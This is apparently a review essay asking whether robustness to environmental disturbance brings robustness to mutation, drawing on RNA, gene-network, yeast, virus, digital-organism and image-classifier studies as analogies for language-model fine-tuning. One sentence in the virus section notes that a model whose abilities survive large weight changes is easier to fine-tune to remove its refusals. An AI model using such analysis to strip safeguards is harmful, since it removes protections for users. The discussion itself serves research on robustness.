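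Sewall Wright answered the dominance question by arguing that robustness comes from chemistry. The output of a chain of reactions rises with the amount of an enzyme but levels off. If, for example, the output is E/(1 + E), where E is the amount of enzyme, then losing half the enzyme reduces output by a third at E = 1 but by only 9 percent at E = 9. Selection for higher output increases E, which also makes the output more robust to mutation, even if conditions never vary. De Visser and colleagues call this intrinsic robustness.

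Siegal and Bergman (2002), in *Waddington's canalization revisited*, extended the intrinsic explanation to networks of genes that switch one another on and off. They simulated populations of 500 individuals, each with ten genes and a table of how strongly each gene affects the others. The computer started from a fixed pattern of gene activity and updated all the genes repeatedly. An individual survived only if its pattern settled within 100 steps. Over 400 generations the networks became much less sensitive to mutation, even when Siegal and Bergman did not select for any particular final pattern. This also happened when they let each couple keep producing offspring until one settled, so that couples with many failed offspring were not at a disadvantage.

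Among networks with three quarters of possible connections, the share of mutations that left a network able to settle rose from 73 to 95 percent. Sparser networks gained less robustness. Siegal and Bergman conclude that complex development may make canalization inevitable. Their model has no varying environment, so congruence cannot explain the result. But it selects strongly for stability, and its mutation rate is one per ten offspring, far higher than in the example above.

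Congruence and intrinsic robustness have different implications for carry-over. Under congruence, organisms from variable environments should withstand mutations better than those from stable ones, whereas under the intrinsic explanation both groups should do about equally well. Even then, robustness to environmental change and robustness to mutations could still be correlated.

### Heat and mutation in RNA

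RNA is the clearest case for congruence because researchers can calculate both kinds of robustness from the same physics. An RNA molecule is a chain built from four kinds of chemical unit, and it folds where units pair with one another. The sequence is inherited, and the folded shape is the trait. One sequence can take many shapes, and the molecule moves among them. Each shape S has an energy G, lower for more stable shapes, and the molecule spends this share of its time in it:

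$$P(S) = \frac{e^{-G_S/kT}}{\sum_i e^{-G_i/kT}}$$

T is the temperature and k is a physical constant, and at body temperature kT is about 0.616 kilocalories per mole. In an example from a lecture at the Collège de France, a molecule spends 16 percent of its time in its most stable shape and 14 percent in another whose energy is 0.1 kilocalories per mole higher.

Heat and mutation both change the ratio G/kT. Heat raises T, which gives the less stable shapes a larger share. A mutation changes G, for instance by breaking a pair. If a molecule has only two shapes, one useful and one useless, and the useful one is more stable by 1 kilocalorie, the molecule spends 84 percent of its time in the useful shape. A mutation that makes this shape 2 kilocalories less stable cuts that share to 16 percent. With an initial stability gap of 4 kilocalories, the same mutation cuts the share from 99.8 percent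 to 96 percent. The wider gap protects the useful shape from both heat and mutation.

*Plasticity, Evolvability, and Modularity in RNA* (Ancel and Fontana, 2000) simulated the evolution of RNA molecules toward a target shape. The environmental disturbance in the model is each molecule's spontaneous changes of shape at constant temperature. Sequences that kept their shape despite this disturbance also kept it under mutation, a link the paper calls plastogenetic congruence. The simulations also produced the closest result in this literature to resistance to fine-tuning. According to Siegal and Bergman, selection for a stable shape eventually stopped evolution because mutations no longer produced new shapes.

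Ancel and Fontana based their simulations on experimental folding data and did not add a rule linking the two kinds of robustness. But in RNA, both kinds of disturbance act on the same short list of energies, so a link is almost unavoidable. Most organisms have many more places where a disturbance can act. In *Evo-Devo with RNA*, Fontana warns that folding is not a model of how an organism develops, because it has no counterpart to the networks that control genes during growth.

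The link is weaker in natural RNA molecules. Shu, Bo and colleagues (2007), in *In silico genetic robustness analysis of microRNA secondary structures*, studied the hairpin-shaped precursors of 1,082 microRNAs, short molecules that regulate genes, from six species. For each precursor, they computed the shape of every single-unit mutant and compared the changes with those in 1,000 artificial sequences that fold into similar hairpins. About 73 percent of the natural sequences were significantly more robust to mutation than the artificial ones, and 84 percent folded more stably. The correlation between the advantage in robustness and the advantage in stability was 0.40, or 0.43 when the comparison was with random sequences instead. Shu and colleagues describe this correlation as not strong, and more than four fifths of the variation in one advantage is unexplained by the other.

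Shu and colleagues favor congruence, but Borenstein and Ruppin had inferred direct selection for genetic robustness from similar data. When they used a different set of artificial hairpins, most of the extra stability disappeared but the extra robustness to mutation remained.

Rodrigo and Fares (2012), in *Describing the structural robustness landscape of bacterial small RNAs*, show that estimates of RNA robustness depend strongly on which artificial sequences are used for comparison. They took 79 regulatory RNAs from the bacterium *Escherichia coli* and built three sets of artificial sequences with the same most stable shapes. Compared with the simplest set, 32 percent of the natural RNAs were significantly more robust to mutation. Compared with the set they consider least biased, which also allowed paired units to change together, only 1 percent were. They also tested 100 microRNA precursors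 from a worm and found none to be significantly robust, whereas an earlier analysis had found 37 percent. Claims that evolution made natural RNA unusually robust therefore look doubtful.

In the stricter comparison, Rodrigo and Fares still found that the two kinds of robustness "strongly correlate" across the bacterial molecules, and the same molecule was the most robust in both respects. When they let one sequence drift at random, keeping only mutations that preserved its shape, its robustness to mutation and to the environment rose and fell together, although neither was under selection. Individual mutations, however, sometimes raised one and lowered the other.

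This strong correlation partly results from how Rodrigo and Fares defined the environment. They simulated an environmental change by randomly altering all the energies in the folding calculation, typically by up to about 20 percent. The same energies determine a mutation's effect, so their method nearly builds in the correlation. Ancel and Fontana had instead used the molecule's wandering among shapes, which was only loosely related to the new measure. By the older measure, the bacterial molecules were more sensitive to the environment than artificial ones, not less. Whether RNA supports congruence therefore depends partly on which disturbance counts as "the environment".

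Rodrigo and Fares made one comparison in which the surroundings differed. *Buchnera aphidicola* is a bacterium that lives inside aphids, where conditions hardly change. One of its RNA molecules was less robust to both disturbances than the same molecule in free-living bacteria, as congruence predicts. The evidence is thin because it concerns a single gene, and the result for mutation fell just short of significance until they added 15 more strains of *E. coli*, which are too closely related to count as independent cases. Bacteria that live inside insects also tend to have small populations that accumulate harmful mutations, which could make their RNA fragile even if the steady environment had no effect.

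### Noise and mutation in gene networks

The two kinds of robustness can vary more independently in gene networks than in RNA, and gene networks more closely resemble neural networks. Each gene's activity is a weighted sum of the other genes' activities passed through a nonlinear function, and a mutation changes a weight. In 2007, Kaneko and, separately, Ciliberti and colleagues noticed that networks robust to noise also tended to be robust to mutation (reviewed in Le Rouzic, 2022, *Gene network robustness as a multivariate character*). But stability alone could explain this correlation. In Siegal and Bergman's simulations, selection for networks that settle into a stable state produced robustness to mutation, and Masel found in 2004 that it also produces robustness to the environment.

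Researchers can also look for the correlation in networks that never evolved. Shreif and Periwal (2014), in *A Network Characteristic That Correlates Environmental and Genetic Robustness*, generated random networks of 3 to 30 interacting components, with equations like those that describe enzymes. They raised the input and measured how far the output had moved once it settled, then changed the constants in the equations and measured the effect on the output. These two measurements are close counterparts of input robustness and weight robustness. Since the networks had not been selected for either kind of robustness, any correlation had to come from the equations and from the requirement that every network reach a steady output.

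Shreif and Periwal say a network has transient responsiveness if its output responds to a new input and then relaxes. They separated these networks from those whose output either never responds or moves steadily to a new level.

| Components | Correlation, transient response | Slope, transient response | Correlation, other networks | Slope, other networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
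| 5 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| 15 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| 30 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

A slope of 1 would mean that the two kinds of robustness rise in proportion. Transient response makes the slope steeper at every size but does not consistently make the correlation stronger, so "correlates" in the paper's title slightly overstates the result. With correlations of 0.3 to 0.6, an environment that favored networks one standard deviation above average in input robustness would also raise robustness to changed constants by about 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations, a by-product smaller than the gain in input robustness itself.

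The correlation also depends strongly on the network's wiring. It reached 0.97 in some three-component networks with a particular feedback loop, but disappeared when the same networks also contained a path that activated the output and another that suppressed it.

Le Rouzic asked how far selection can change robustness to noise and robustness to mutation independently. The study simulated networks of six genes and measured how much their activity changed after noise at the start of development, noise at the end, an inherited mutation and a mutation at the end. The fifth measure was whether activity settled down. The model has no separate gene for robustness and no rule that links the measures, so any correlation between them must come from how the networks run. Among 10,000 random networks, all the correlations were positive, from 0.62 to 0.97, and a single factor accounted for 82 percent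 of the variation.

The highest figure is less impressive than it looks because it compares noise and mutation at the end of development, where Le Rouzic lets the network run for only one more step. Over one step, as in a single layer of a neural network, changing the activities has nearly the same effect as changing the weights, and neither changes the output much where the curve is flat. The lowest figure, 0.62, compares noise at the start with mutation at the end, so the two disturbances pass through different amounts of development.

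Le Rouzic then simulated populations of 1,000 networks for 10,000 generations, selecting directly for more or less of each kind of robustness. The other kinds always changed in the same direction, by 10 to 100 percent as much as the selected kind. When Le Rouzic selected for more of one kind and less of another, every pair still diverged, but more slowly. Networks with identical final activity could differ widely in robustness, just as neural networks that compute the same function can differ in how well they tolerate changes to their weights.

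Robustness to mutation had much less room to improve than robustness to early noise. After selection in opposite directions, populations differed by a factor of up to a hundred billion in the variation caused by early noise, but by a factor of only 10 to 100 in the variation caused by mutation, even when selection acted directly on robustness to mutation. As the networks evolved, the correlation between the effects of early noise and inherited mutation went from near 0.3 to between about 0.15 and 0.6, depending on the selection. In this model, greater robustness to noise brings some robustness to mutation, but selecting for more robustness of either kind weakens the link.

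These simulations also bear on the intrinsic explanation. In Le Rouzic's control populations, which were selected for the right gene activity but not directly for robustness, robustness to mutation hardly evolved unless mutations were larger or more frequent than usual. Siegal and Bergman's mutations were ten times as frequent, and each replaced a weight with a new random number instead of changing it slightly. Their simulation also removed networks that failed to settle, whereas Le Rouzic's kept them. Either difference could explain why they found so much robustness. Le Rouzic also cites a 2018 model by Odorico and colleagues, who selected networks to stay at an equilibrium but not to return to it. Those networks became robust to mutation but sensitive to the environment, so gene networks can acquire one kind of robustness while losing the other.

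### Survival of the flattest

Once mutations are frequent enough, genetic robustness no longer has to be a by-product. Consider two clonal types. The fast type has 1.5 offspring for every one that the sturdy type has, but 80 percent of its mutations are fatal, compared with 30 percent for the sturdy type. If each offspring has U new mutations on average, the expected numbers of surviving offspring are

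$$\text{fast: } 1.5\, e^{-0.8U} \qquad\qquad \text{sturdy: } e^{-0.3U}$$

With U = 0.1, the fast type has 1.38 survivors for every 0.97 of the sturdy type and soon takes over. With U = 2, it has 0.30 for every 0.55 and disappears. The two types have equal numbers of survivors at about U = 0.8. Wilke and colleagues named this effect "survival of the flattest" in 2001, in work on digital organisms, which are self-copying computer programs that mutate. On a plot of fitness against genotype, the fast type is a high, narrow peak and the sturdy type is a low, broad one. Hermisson and Wagner cite the work as showing that the broad peak can outcompete the narrow one.

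Nothing in this example depends on the environment. At low mutation rates the same pressure exists but is too weak to matter much. Hermisson and Wagner discuss models in which a population drifts among equally fit genotypes and becomes concentrated in those where the fewest mutations are harmful. Small fitness differences among those genotypes can disrupt this concentration, because the advantage of a robust genotype is only about as large as the mutation rate. Rodrigo and Fares therefore expect direct selection for genetic robustness only in organisms that mutate very often, such as viruses.

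Adding random noise to a neural network's weights during training, as Chen and colleagues did, is the closest counterpart to a high mutation rate. Ordinary training on varied inputs adds no such noise, so any weight robustness it produces would have to be a by-product.

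## Experiments on yeast, bacteria and viruses

Biologists keep a library of yeast strains, each missing one gene, that covers nearly every gene yeast can live without. Several laboratories have tested these strains in quite different ways, so researchers can check, gene by gene, whether what protects a cell from its surroundings also protects it from mutation, as it often does in the simulations.

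### Shared protection in yeast

*Genes Confer Similar Robustness to Environmental, Stochastic, and Genetic Perturbations in Yeast* (Lehner, 2010) uses these tests to give each strain three scores. The environmental score is the number of conditions in which the strain grows poorly. The genetic score comes from crossing the strain with many others, each lacking a different gene, and counting how often losing both genes kills or weakens the cell more than expected from the two separate losses. The score for random variation measures how much the strain's cells differ in shape despite having the same genes and surroundings. A high score on any of the three suggests that the missing gene normally helps keep the cell stable.

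When Lehner ranked the strains on each score, the environmental and genetic rankings correlated at 0.39 across 4,656 genes. The ranking for random variation correlated at only about 0.2 with either of the other two in the larger data sets.

Some of the environmental conditions were drugs, which could have inflated the correlation because blocking a protein with a drug has much the same effect as deleting its gene. Without the drug conditions, the correlation was still 0.34.

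The correlation of 0.39 is about as high as the agreement between two laboratories measuring the same kind of robustness. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.39 for environmental robustness and 0.41 for genetic robustness, so much of the disagreement is probably noise. The standard correction divides the correlation between two quantities by the square root of the product of those two figures, here about 0.40. For single pairs of data sets, the typical correlation between genetic and environmental scores was about 0.32, which the correction raises to about 0.8. This is a rough guess because it assumes that the laboratories' errors were independent, although they all worked with the same strains.

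So the two kinds of protection overlap a good deal in yeast. But no yeast evolved in this study, and if deleting a gene weakens both kinds, that shows only that the gene contributed to both. Lehner infers that selection for coping with the environment would often raise genetic robustness as a side effect. This is plausible, but the same correlation could appear if selection had favored both kinds directly, or if both result from how cells are built. Similarly, if we removed a neural network's components one at a time and found that the removals that hurt it on unfamiliar inputs also made it fragile to weight changes, that would be evidence that the two kinds of robustness share a mechanism, but not that one carries over to the other.

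The genetic score is also incomplete because it counts the second mutations that do more harm when the gene is missing, but not the ones that do less. A gene that made a hundred mutations milder and another hundred worse would still score as a strong protector.

### A contrary result in bacteria

Cooper, Morby and colleagues had earlier found the opposite tendency in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, in *Effect of random and hub gene disruptions on environmental and mutational robustness* (2006). They made twelve strains, five lacking major regulators, which control many other genes, and seven with a randomly hit gene disrupted. They exposed each strain to fifteen stresses, including antibiotics, metals, acid and salt, at doses chosen to cut the original strain's growth by about half. To test robustness to mutation, they made thirty versions of each strain, each with a piece of DNA inserted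 at a random place. In both tests they compared growth with and without the disturbance, so a strain didn't count as fragile just because it grew slowly.

Strains that coped better with stress tended to cope worse with mutation. The correlation was −0.41, and a result that strong would occur by chance about 16 times in 100. One strain was far more sensitive to stress than the rest. Without it, the correlation was −0.64, which would occur by chance 3 times in 100. Leaving out a strain after seeing the data makes the second result hard to trust, and Cooper and colleagues warn against reading too much into so few strains.

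A bigger problem is that the insertions had little effect on growth. On average, they raised it by about 2 percent in the strains without a major regulator and lowered it by 0.4 percent in the others. The bacteria grew in a rich broth that supplied most of what they needed, so many of their genes probably mattered little. (In an earlier experiment in a poorer medium, insertions lowered growth by an average of 2.75 percent.) With so little damage, it was hard to compare the strains' genetic robustness.

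In one strain the insertions sped up growth by about 6 percent on average, possibly because the bacteria picked up other, compensating mutations while the team was building the strains. By the study's measure this strain was very robust, because mutation did not slow it down. But if robustness means constancy, a strain whose growth changes by 6 percent is less robust than one whose growth hardly changes. Lehner's positive correlation deserves more weight, because it comes from more than four thousand yeast strains, while this study used twelve strains and a doubtful measure.

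### By-product or direct selection

Proulx, Nuzhdin and Promislow (2007), in *Direct Selection on Genetic Robustness Revealed in the Yeast Transcriptome*, tried to find out where yeast's genetic robustness came from. They measured the environmental robustness of 5,266 genes by how steady each gene's activity stayed across 35 experiments with heat, chemicals and other stresses. They measured genetic robustness in two ways, by how steady each gene's activity stayed across many strains that each lacked some other gene, and across 30 wild strains from Californian vineyards, all grown in identical conditions.

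All three kinds of robustness were positively but weakly correlated. Environmental robustness had a correlation of 0.26 with robustness to gene loss and 0.13 with robustness to genetic differences among wild strains. The correlation between the two genetic measures was 0.18.

To separate congruence from direct selection, Proulx and colleagues used the theory that the benefit of genetic robustness depends on how many mutations a gene can mask, and hardly at all on how much harm each one does. A protein with many partners could compensate for mutations in all of them, so direct selection should make the activity of well-connected genes especially stable under mutation. If genetic robustness were only a by-product of environmental robustness, well-connected genes should be no more stable under mutation than their environmental robustness predicts.

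They found the pattern. The number of partners correlated at about 0.10 with each genetic measure and 0.04 with the environmental one. The two genetic measures still correlated at 0.15 with each other after the team controlled for environmental robustness. They conclude that congruence may explain part of yeast's genetic robustness but can't explain all of it.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. A correlation of 0.10 accounts for about 1 percent of the variation. Removing environmental robustness statistically also works only if the 35 experiments captured it well, and they are a small sample of the conditions yeast encounters in the wild. If they captured half of it, the other half would remain in the data and could produce a correlation between the two genetic measures even if congruence alone explained genetic robustness.

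Proulx and colleagues also found the opposite of one of their predictions. By two of their measures, the activity of genes that matter more to the cell was less steady across environments. They reasonably suggest that many important genes are supposed to respond to the environment, for example by switching on in the heat. If so, steady activity isn't always a sign of robustness. The same difficulty applies to language models, since a good answer for a child differs from a good answer for a doctor.

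### Hsp90 and hidden variation

According to Lehner, the yeast genes that protect against the most mutations tend to code for chaperones or for proteins that package DNA. The most famous of them is the chaperone Hsp90. *HSP90 as an evolutionary capacitor drives adaptive eye size reduction via atonal* (2025) reports that about a tenth of the cell's proteins interact with Hsp90, directly or indirectly. Under stress, many proteins lose their shape at once and Hsp90 may run short. Hsp90 is the obvious candidate for a single molecule that protects against both heat and mutation.

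Rutherford and Lindquist (1998), in *Hsp90 as a capacitor for morphological evolution*, used a mutation or a drug to impair Hsp90 in fruit flies. Deformities appeared in nearly every part of the adult body, but which part was affected depended on the flies' ancestry, so one strain might have deformed eyes and another deformed wings. After Rutherford and Lindquist bred from the affected flies for some generations, the deformities appeared even in flies with working Hsp90. The gene variants that caused them must already have been in the population without visible effect. The natural interpretation is that Hsp90 hides the effects of mutations, so they build up unseen until heat or some other stress overwhelms it.

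Critics offered the simpler explanation that Hsp90's failure had caused new mutations. This can happen because Hsp90 folds some of the proteins needed to repair DNA. But Tawfeeq, Voordeckers and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mutational robustness and the role of buffer genes in evolvability* that mild heat and drugs repeatedly bring out the same deformities, which random new mutations would be unlikely to do.

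A second objection is harder to answer. Even if the variants were there all along, the appearance of their effects doesn't show that the flies had become less robust to mutation. Suppose a gene has two versions, A and B, and there are 100 possible harmful mutations. Version A hides the effects of mutations 1 to 50, and version B hides those of 26 to 75. Each hides 50, so they give equal robustness. In a population with version A, selection removes mutations 51 to 100, because their effects show, and leaves 1 to 50. If a biologist then replaces A with B, mutations 1 to 25 have visible effects, and A looks like a protector that has been lost. But if the population had started with B, it would have kept mutations 26 to 75, and replacing B with A would have exposed 51 to 75, so B would have looked like the protector instead.

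Selection has already sorted the mutations in any natural population by whether the normal gene hides their effects, so a fair test needs mutations that selection has not sorted. The same applies to neural networks. A collection of published fine-tuned models probably leaves out many of the runs that broke the model, so it would make the original model look more tolerant of fine-tuning than it is.

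### HTZ1 and new mutations

Richardson and colleagues ran the fair test on HTZ1, a yeast gene for one of the proteins that package DNA, in *Histone Variant HTZ1 Shows Extensive Epistasis with, but Does Not Increase Robustness* (2013). They had good reason to expect HTZ1 to protect against mutation, because an earlier search had found that genetically identical yeast cells vary more in shape without it, and deleting it increases the differences in gene activity between two yeast species.

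The mutations came from yeast lines that other researchers had bred for about 2,060 generations, restarting each line from a single cell roughly every 20 generations to keep selection weak. Each line had probably gained about eight single-letter changes in its DNA and several hundred changes in repetitive stretches. Richardson and colleagues took 79 of these lines and made a copy of each without HTZ1, so that every set of mutations existed with and without the gene. They photographed the cells and reduced 187 measurements of cell shape to 33.

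Losing HTZ1 made genetically identical cells more variable on all 33 measures, and clearly so on 30. If HTZ1 also protected against mutation, the 79 lines should have differed more from one another without it, but overall they didn't. Richardson and colleagues found a clear change in the spread of the lines on only nine measures. Without HTZ1, the lines differed more on four of these and less on five.

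HTZ1 did interact with the mutations. Removing it had a large effect on many lines, but the effect differed from line to line. On a typical measure, some normal-looking lines became odd while others went from odd to normal, and the overall spread stayed about the same. Lehner's genetic score would have missed the shifts toward normal, because it can't count mutations that become milder.

HTZ1 therefore protects cell shape against random disturbances but gives no overall protection against new mutations. This result covers one gene and one kind of trait, so it doesn't overturn the correlation across thousands of genes. But if other highly connected genes behave the same way, part of that correlation reflects how many mutations a gene interacts with rather than how many it makes harmless.

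The same test has since counted against the idea that Hsp90 generally hides the effects of mutations. *Selection Transforms the Landscape of Genetic Variation Interacting with Hsp90* (Geiler-Samerotte, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) confirmed that Hsp90 tends to hide the variation found in natural yeast. But in strains with new mutations that selection had not yet filtered, blocking Hsp90 made the strains less different from one another, so Hsp90 had more often been strengthening the effects of those mutations than hiding them. *Modifiers of the Genotype–Phenotype Map* (2016) attributes the contrast to selection, which removes harmful mutations whose effects Hsp90 strengthens but not those whose effects it hides, so the hidden ones are what remain in nature.

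Other evidence suggests that some chaperones do protect against new mutations. Tawfeeq and colleagues describe an experiment on *E. coli* in which extra GroEL, a different chaperone, let enzymes keep working with more laboratory-made mutations than they otherwise could. Among worms with a particular harmful mutation, those that happened to make more Hsp90 were less likely to develop badly. But these results cover only certain proteins and mutations, and it is still unknown whether any chaperone makes a whole organism more robust to mutation in general.

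### Selection for something new

These results all concern mutations that were not selected for their effects. A trait that survives such mutations might still change quickly under selection, which is a closer parallel to fine-tuning.

Some evidence suggests that robustness weakens the response to selection. *Control of Canalization and Evolvability by Hsp90* (2006) calculated how strongly seven traits in flies would respond, and for six of them the predicted response was larger when Hsp90 was impaired. For some bristle numbers, which normally vary little, it was up to fourteen times as large. These predictions come from measured variation, and nobody bred the flies to test them.

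The Mexican cavefish may be a natural example. It descends from sighted surface fish, and eyes waste energy in the dark. Tawfeeq and colleagues report that Rohner and colleagues blocked Hsp90 in fish embryos and got a wider range of eye sizes, both larger and smaller. Fish with smaller eyes had offspring with smaller eyes. Cave water contains less salt than surface water, and raising embryos in low-salt water also widened the range. Normal development may therefore have protected the eye from selection until the cave environment weakened that protection.

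Robustness had the opposite effect in φ6, a virus that infects bacteria. In an earlier experiment, biologists had kept some populations so sparse that nearly every infected cell contained a single virus. In other populations, two or three viruses usually shared a cell. When viruses share a cell, a working protein from one can stand in for another's broken protein, so selection for robustness in each virus weakens. After 300 generations, random mutations did more damage to viruses from the crowded populations, and the biologists called these viruses brittle and the others robust. Both groups had lived on the same bacteria at the same temperature, so the robust group did not get its robustness from a varied environment.

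In *Robustness promotes evolvability of thermotolerance in an RNA virus*, McBride, Ogbunugafor and Turner (2008) bred twelve robust and twelve brittle viruses to survive heat. Every fifth generation, they held the viruses at 45 °C for five minutes and bred from the survivors. At the start, 14.9 percent of the robust viruses and 13.5 percent of the brittle ones survived, which is no real difference. After 50 generations, survival had improved significantly more in the robust lines, so the viruses that better withstood random mutation also changed faster under selection.

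McBride and colleagues checked some other explanations. When they repeated the procedure without the heat, the two groups did not diverge. McBride and colleagues also counted how often each virus produced mutants resistant to a certain chemical, and the groups were about equal, so a higher mutation rate is probably not the reason. (An earlier count, of mutants able to infect new bacteria, had pointed the other way, and they don't rule it out completely.)

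The 24 viruses came from only six populations, four from each, so they aren't 24 independent cases. In this subset, random mutations had cut fitness by about 11 percent in the robust viruses and 32 percent in the brittle ones. This difference in robustness was not statistically significant, although it had been in the full set of 60.

Goldhill, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Evolvability and robustness in populations of RNA virus Φ6*, repeated the experiment with the six whole populations. By the sixth day, all three robust populations survived heat better than before, while the brittle ones had barely changed. The most useful mutation, in an enzyme the virus uses to break through the bacterium's wall, took over in two of the robust populations and spread to about half of the third. It also took over in one brittle population, which had caught up by the tenth day. Another brittle population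 never acquired it and ended with a weaker mutation.

McBride and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the robust viruses have more stable proteins. Many useful mutations also destabilize the protein they occur in. A protein that is only just stable then stops working, whereas a more stable one keeps its shape and benefits from the mutation. The extra stability that makes random mutations harmless would therefore also let the virus benefit from useful ones. Something similar could happen in a neural network. If a model's general abilities survive large weight changes, someone who wants to remove its refusals can change the weights more without ruining the model.

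Heat is an awkward choice of new trait, however, because more stable proteins would help a virus survive heat anyway, so the robust viruses might have started with an advantage. In preliminary tests on some of them, McBride and colleagues saw better survival at 42 °C, though a virus's survival at that temperature did not predict how much its descendants improved. Goldhill and colleagues found no difference between their whole populations at 42.5 or 45 °C before selection began. They also mention a 2009 experiment by Cuevas and colleagues on another virus, vesicular stomatitis virus, in which robustness brought no advantage and the less robust viruses adapted better to a new host.

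### Time and difficulty in digital organisms

Digital organisms, the self-copying programs in which Wilke and colleagues found survival of the flattest, allow a much larger experiment. Elena and Sanjuán (2008), in *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms*, used programs of 100 instructions that gain extra computing time, and so copy themselves faster, by performing logical operations. They evolved 180 populations at various mutation rates and sizes and kept the 62 resulting programs that could perform all four rewarded operations. They measured robustness exactly, by making every possible single-instruction change to each program and running each altered version.

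The researchers looked most closely at the most robust and the most fragile of these programs, which copied themselves at similar speeds. The new environment rewarded the original four operations and four more.

| Program and environment | Harmful mutations | Neutral mutations | Beneficial mutations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile, old environment | 89.1% | 10.4% | 0.5% |
| Robust, old environment | 56.8% | 39.9% | 3.3% |
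| Fragile, new environment | 80.8% | 18.8% | 0.3% |
| Robust, new environment | 52.8% | 40.5% | 6.6% |

At an intermediate mutation rate, the fragile program's descendants led for about the first 50 generations before the robust program's descendants overtook them, even though about twenty times as many of the robust program's mutations were useful in the new environment. At a tenth of that mutation rate, the fragile program's descendants kept their lead for about 650 generations.

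Elena and Sanjuán attribute the slow start to harmful mutations, which do less damage in the robust program, so selection removes them more slowly. Because the programs copy themselves whole, a useful mutation stays with any harmful ones already in the same program. Over a longer period, the robust population builds up many variants that work equally well, and some of them are one mutation away from an improvement that the original program couldn't reach.

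In a harder environment with 77 rewarded operations, the fragile line was ahead after 100 generations at every mutation rate. After 5,000 generations, the robust line had overtaken it only at the higher rates. Across all 62 programs, robustness was weakly linked to later adaptation. The correlation ended up between about 0.1 and 0.2 in the simpler environment and close to zero or slightly negative in the harder one.

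So robustness can slow or speed up a response to selection, depending on how long selection lasts, how common mutations are and how hard the new task is. The slow start has no obvious counterpart in fine-tuning, which works on a single model and so has no population to clear of harmful mutations.

A simpler point from these results does carry over to models. Tolerance of random mutation is an average over all possible mutations, while adaptation depends only on the few that improve the trait under selection. High tolerance can therefore coexist with useful mutations that are common or have large effects. In the table, the robust program has more neutral mutations than the fragile one, more beneficial ones, and fewer harmful ones. A model that withstands noise and rounding could likewise be easy to retrain.

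These experiments measured how fast a new trait appeared, while the worry with fine-tuning is usually that an old one disappears. One can happen without the other. The digital organisms were still rewarded for their four original operations, so selection favored keeping them, whereas fine-tuning often leaves the old behavior unrewarded. φ6 lost some of its old performance. The mutation that most improved its survival in the heat also slowed its growth at its usual 25 °C, and the robust populations were the first to acquire it.

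## Experiments on image classifiers

Image classifiers need so little compute that researchers can train dozens of them, vary only the inputs during training, then damage the weights and compare the result with an ordinary network. This experiment is very hard to do with organisms. Most of this work uses adversarial training, and most of it gives little evidence that robustness to varied inputs carries over. In the direct tests, networks trained to withstand altered images lost more accuracy than ordinary networks when their weights changed.

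### Adversarial training

An attacker can alter a photograph of a dog so slightly that people see no difference, yet a classifier calls it a truck. Adversarial training tries to prevent this by solving two problems at once:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\lVert x_i' - x_i\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta; x_i')$$

The inner problem is to find the version x′ of each training image that causes the highest loss, without changing any pixel value by more than ε. The outer problem is to find weights θ that keep the loss low on those versions. A common choice for ε is 8/255, or 8 levels on the 0-to-255 brightness scale.

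Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the computer approximates it. It might take ten steps, each time shifting every pixel value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss and pulling back any value that exceeds the limit. It then uses the altered images to take one gradient step on the weights. It has to run the attack again for each new batch because the worst alteration depends on the current weights.

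This kind of variety covers small changes to each image thoroughly but adds no new scenes or objects, so the results are only indirect evidence about a model trained across many different situations.

### Flatness among adversarially trained networks

Adversarially trained networks overfit badly. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) trained such a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. After 200 passes through the data, it withstood attacks on 84 percent of its training images but only 43 percent of its test images. In ordinary training, the corresponding gap in accuracy stays below 10 points.

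To see whether flatness was related to this gap, they moved the weights in random directions and made new attacks on the images for each set of weights. Earlier attempts had reused attacks made for the original weights, which greatly underestimates the loss. Up to about the 103rd pass, when robustness on test images peaked, the gap was small and the loss was flat. After that, the gap widened and the loss became sharper. Four improved versions of adversarial training had smaller gaps and flatter losses than the basic one. The version with the flattest loss stopped training early. It wasn't the most robust on test images, because it had not yet learned to resist many attacks on its training images.

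Wu and colleagues then trained for flatness directly, with a method they call adversarial weight perturbation. It adds a second opponent, who shifts the weights by v:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{v} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{x_i'} L(\theta + v; x_i')$$

Each layer's weights may shift by at most about 0.5 to 1 percent of their size. In each round, the computer attacks the images, moves the weights one step in the direction that raises the loss, calculates the gradient at the shifted weights, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This adds about 8 percent to training time.

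On CIFAR-10, training against the worst weight changes raised the highest robustness to input changes reached during training from 52.8 to 55.4 percent. By the end of training, the ordinary version had overfitted and its robustness was 44.4 percent, compared with 54.7 percent with the weight changes. Random weight noise of up to 30 percent of the weights' size made almost no difference to test robustness, and noise above 60 percent reduced it. The gain from training against the worst weight changes fits the mathematical result that weight robustness implies some input robustness, but it doesn't show the reverse, that training on altered images protects the weights.

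In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele measured flatness in a much larger set of adversarially trained networks. Their average-case measure is the rise in adversarial loss, meaning the loss on attacked images, when random noise of up to half the size of each layer's weights is present. Their worst-case measure uses the most harmful shift they could find within a limit of less than a tenth of a percent. Across all the networks, the average-case measure had a correlation of 0.85 with the adversarial loss on test images, and the worst-case measure had a correlation of 0.54. These are some of the networks:

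| Training method | Error under attack | Average rise in loss | Worst-case rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic adversarial training, ε = 8/255 | 62.8% | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| Larger attacks, ε = 9/255 | 60.9% | 1.33 | 5.84 |
| Different activation function (SiLU) | 60.0% | 1.71 | 4.20 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 54.3% | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| More varied image alterations (AutoAugment) | 54.0% | 0.49 | 0.69 |
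| Additional unlabeled images | 48.9% | 0.32 | 1.20 |

The AutoAugment row is the most relevant to whether robustness to varied inputs carries over to the weights. AutoAugment applies a wide range of changes to the training images, such as rotations and color shifts, but does not directly target the weights. The loss still became much flatter by both measures, and in the worst case it was flatter than after training that did target the weights. Training on additional images had a similar effect.

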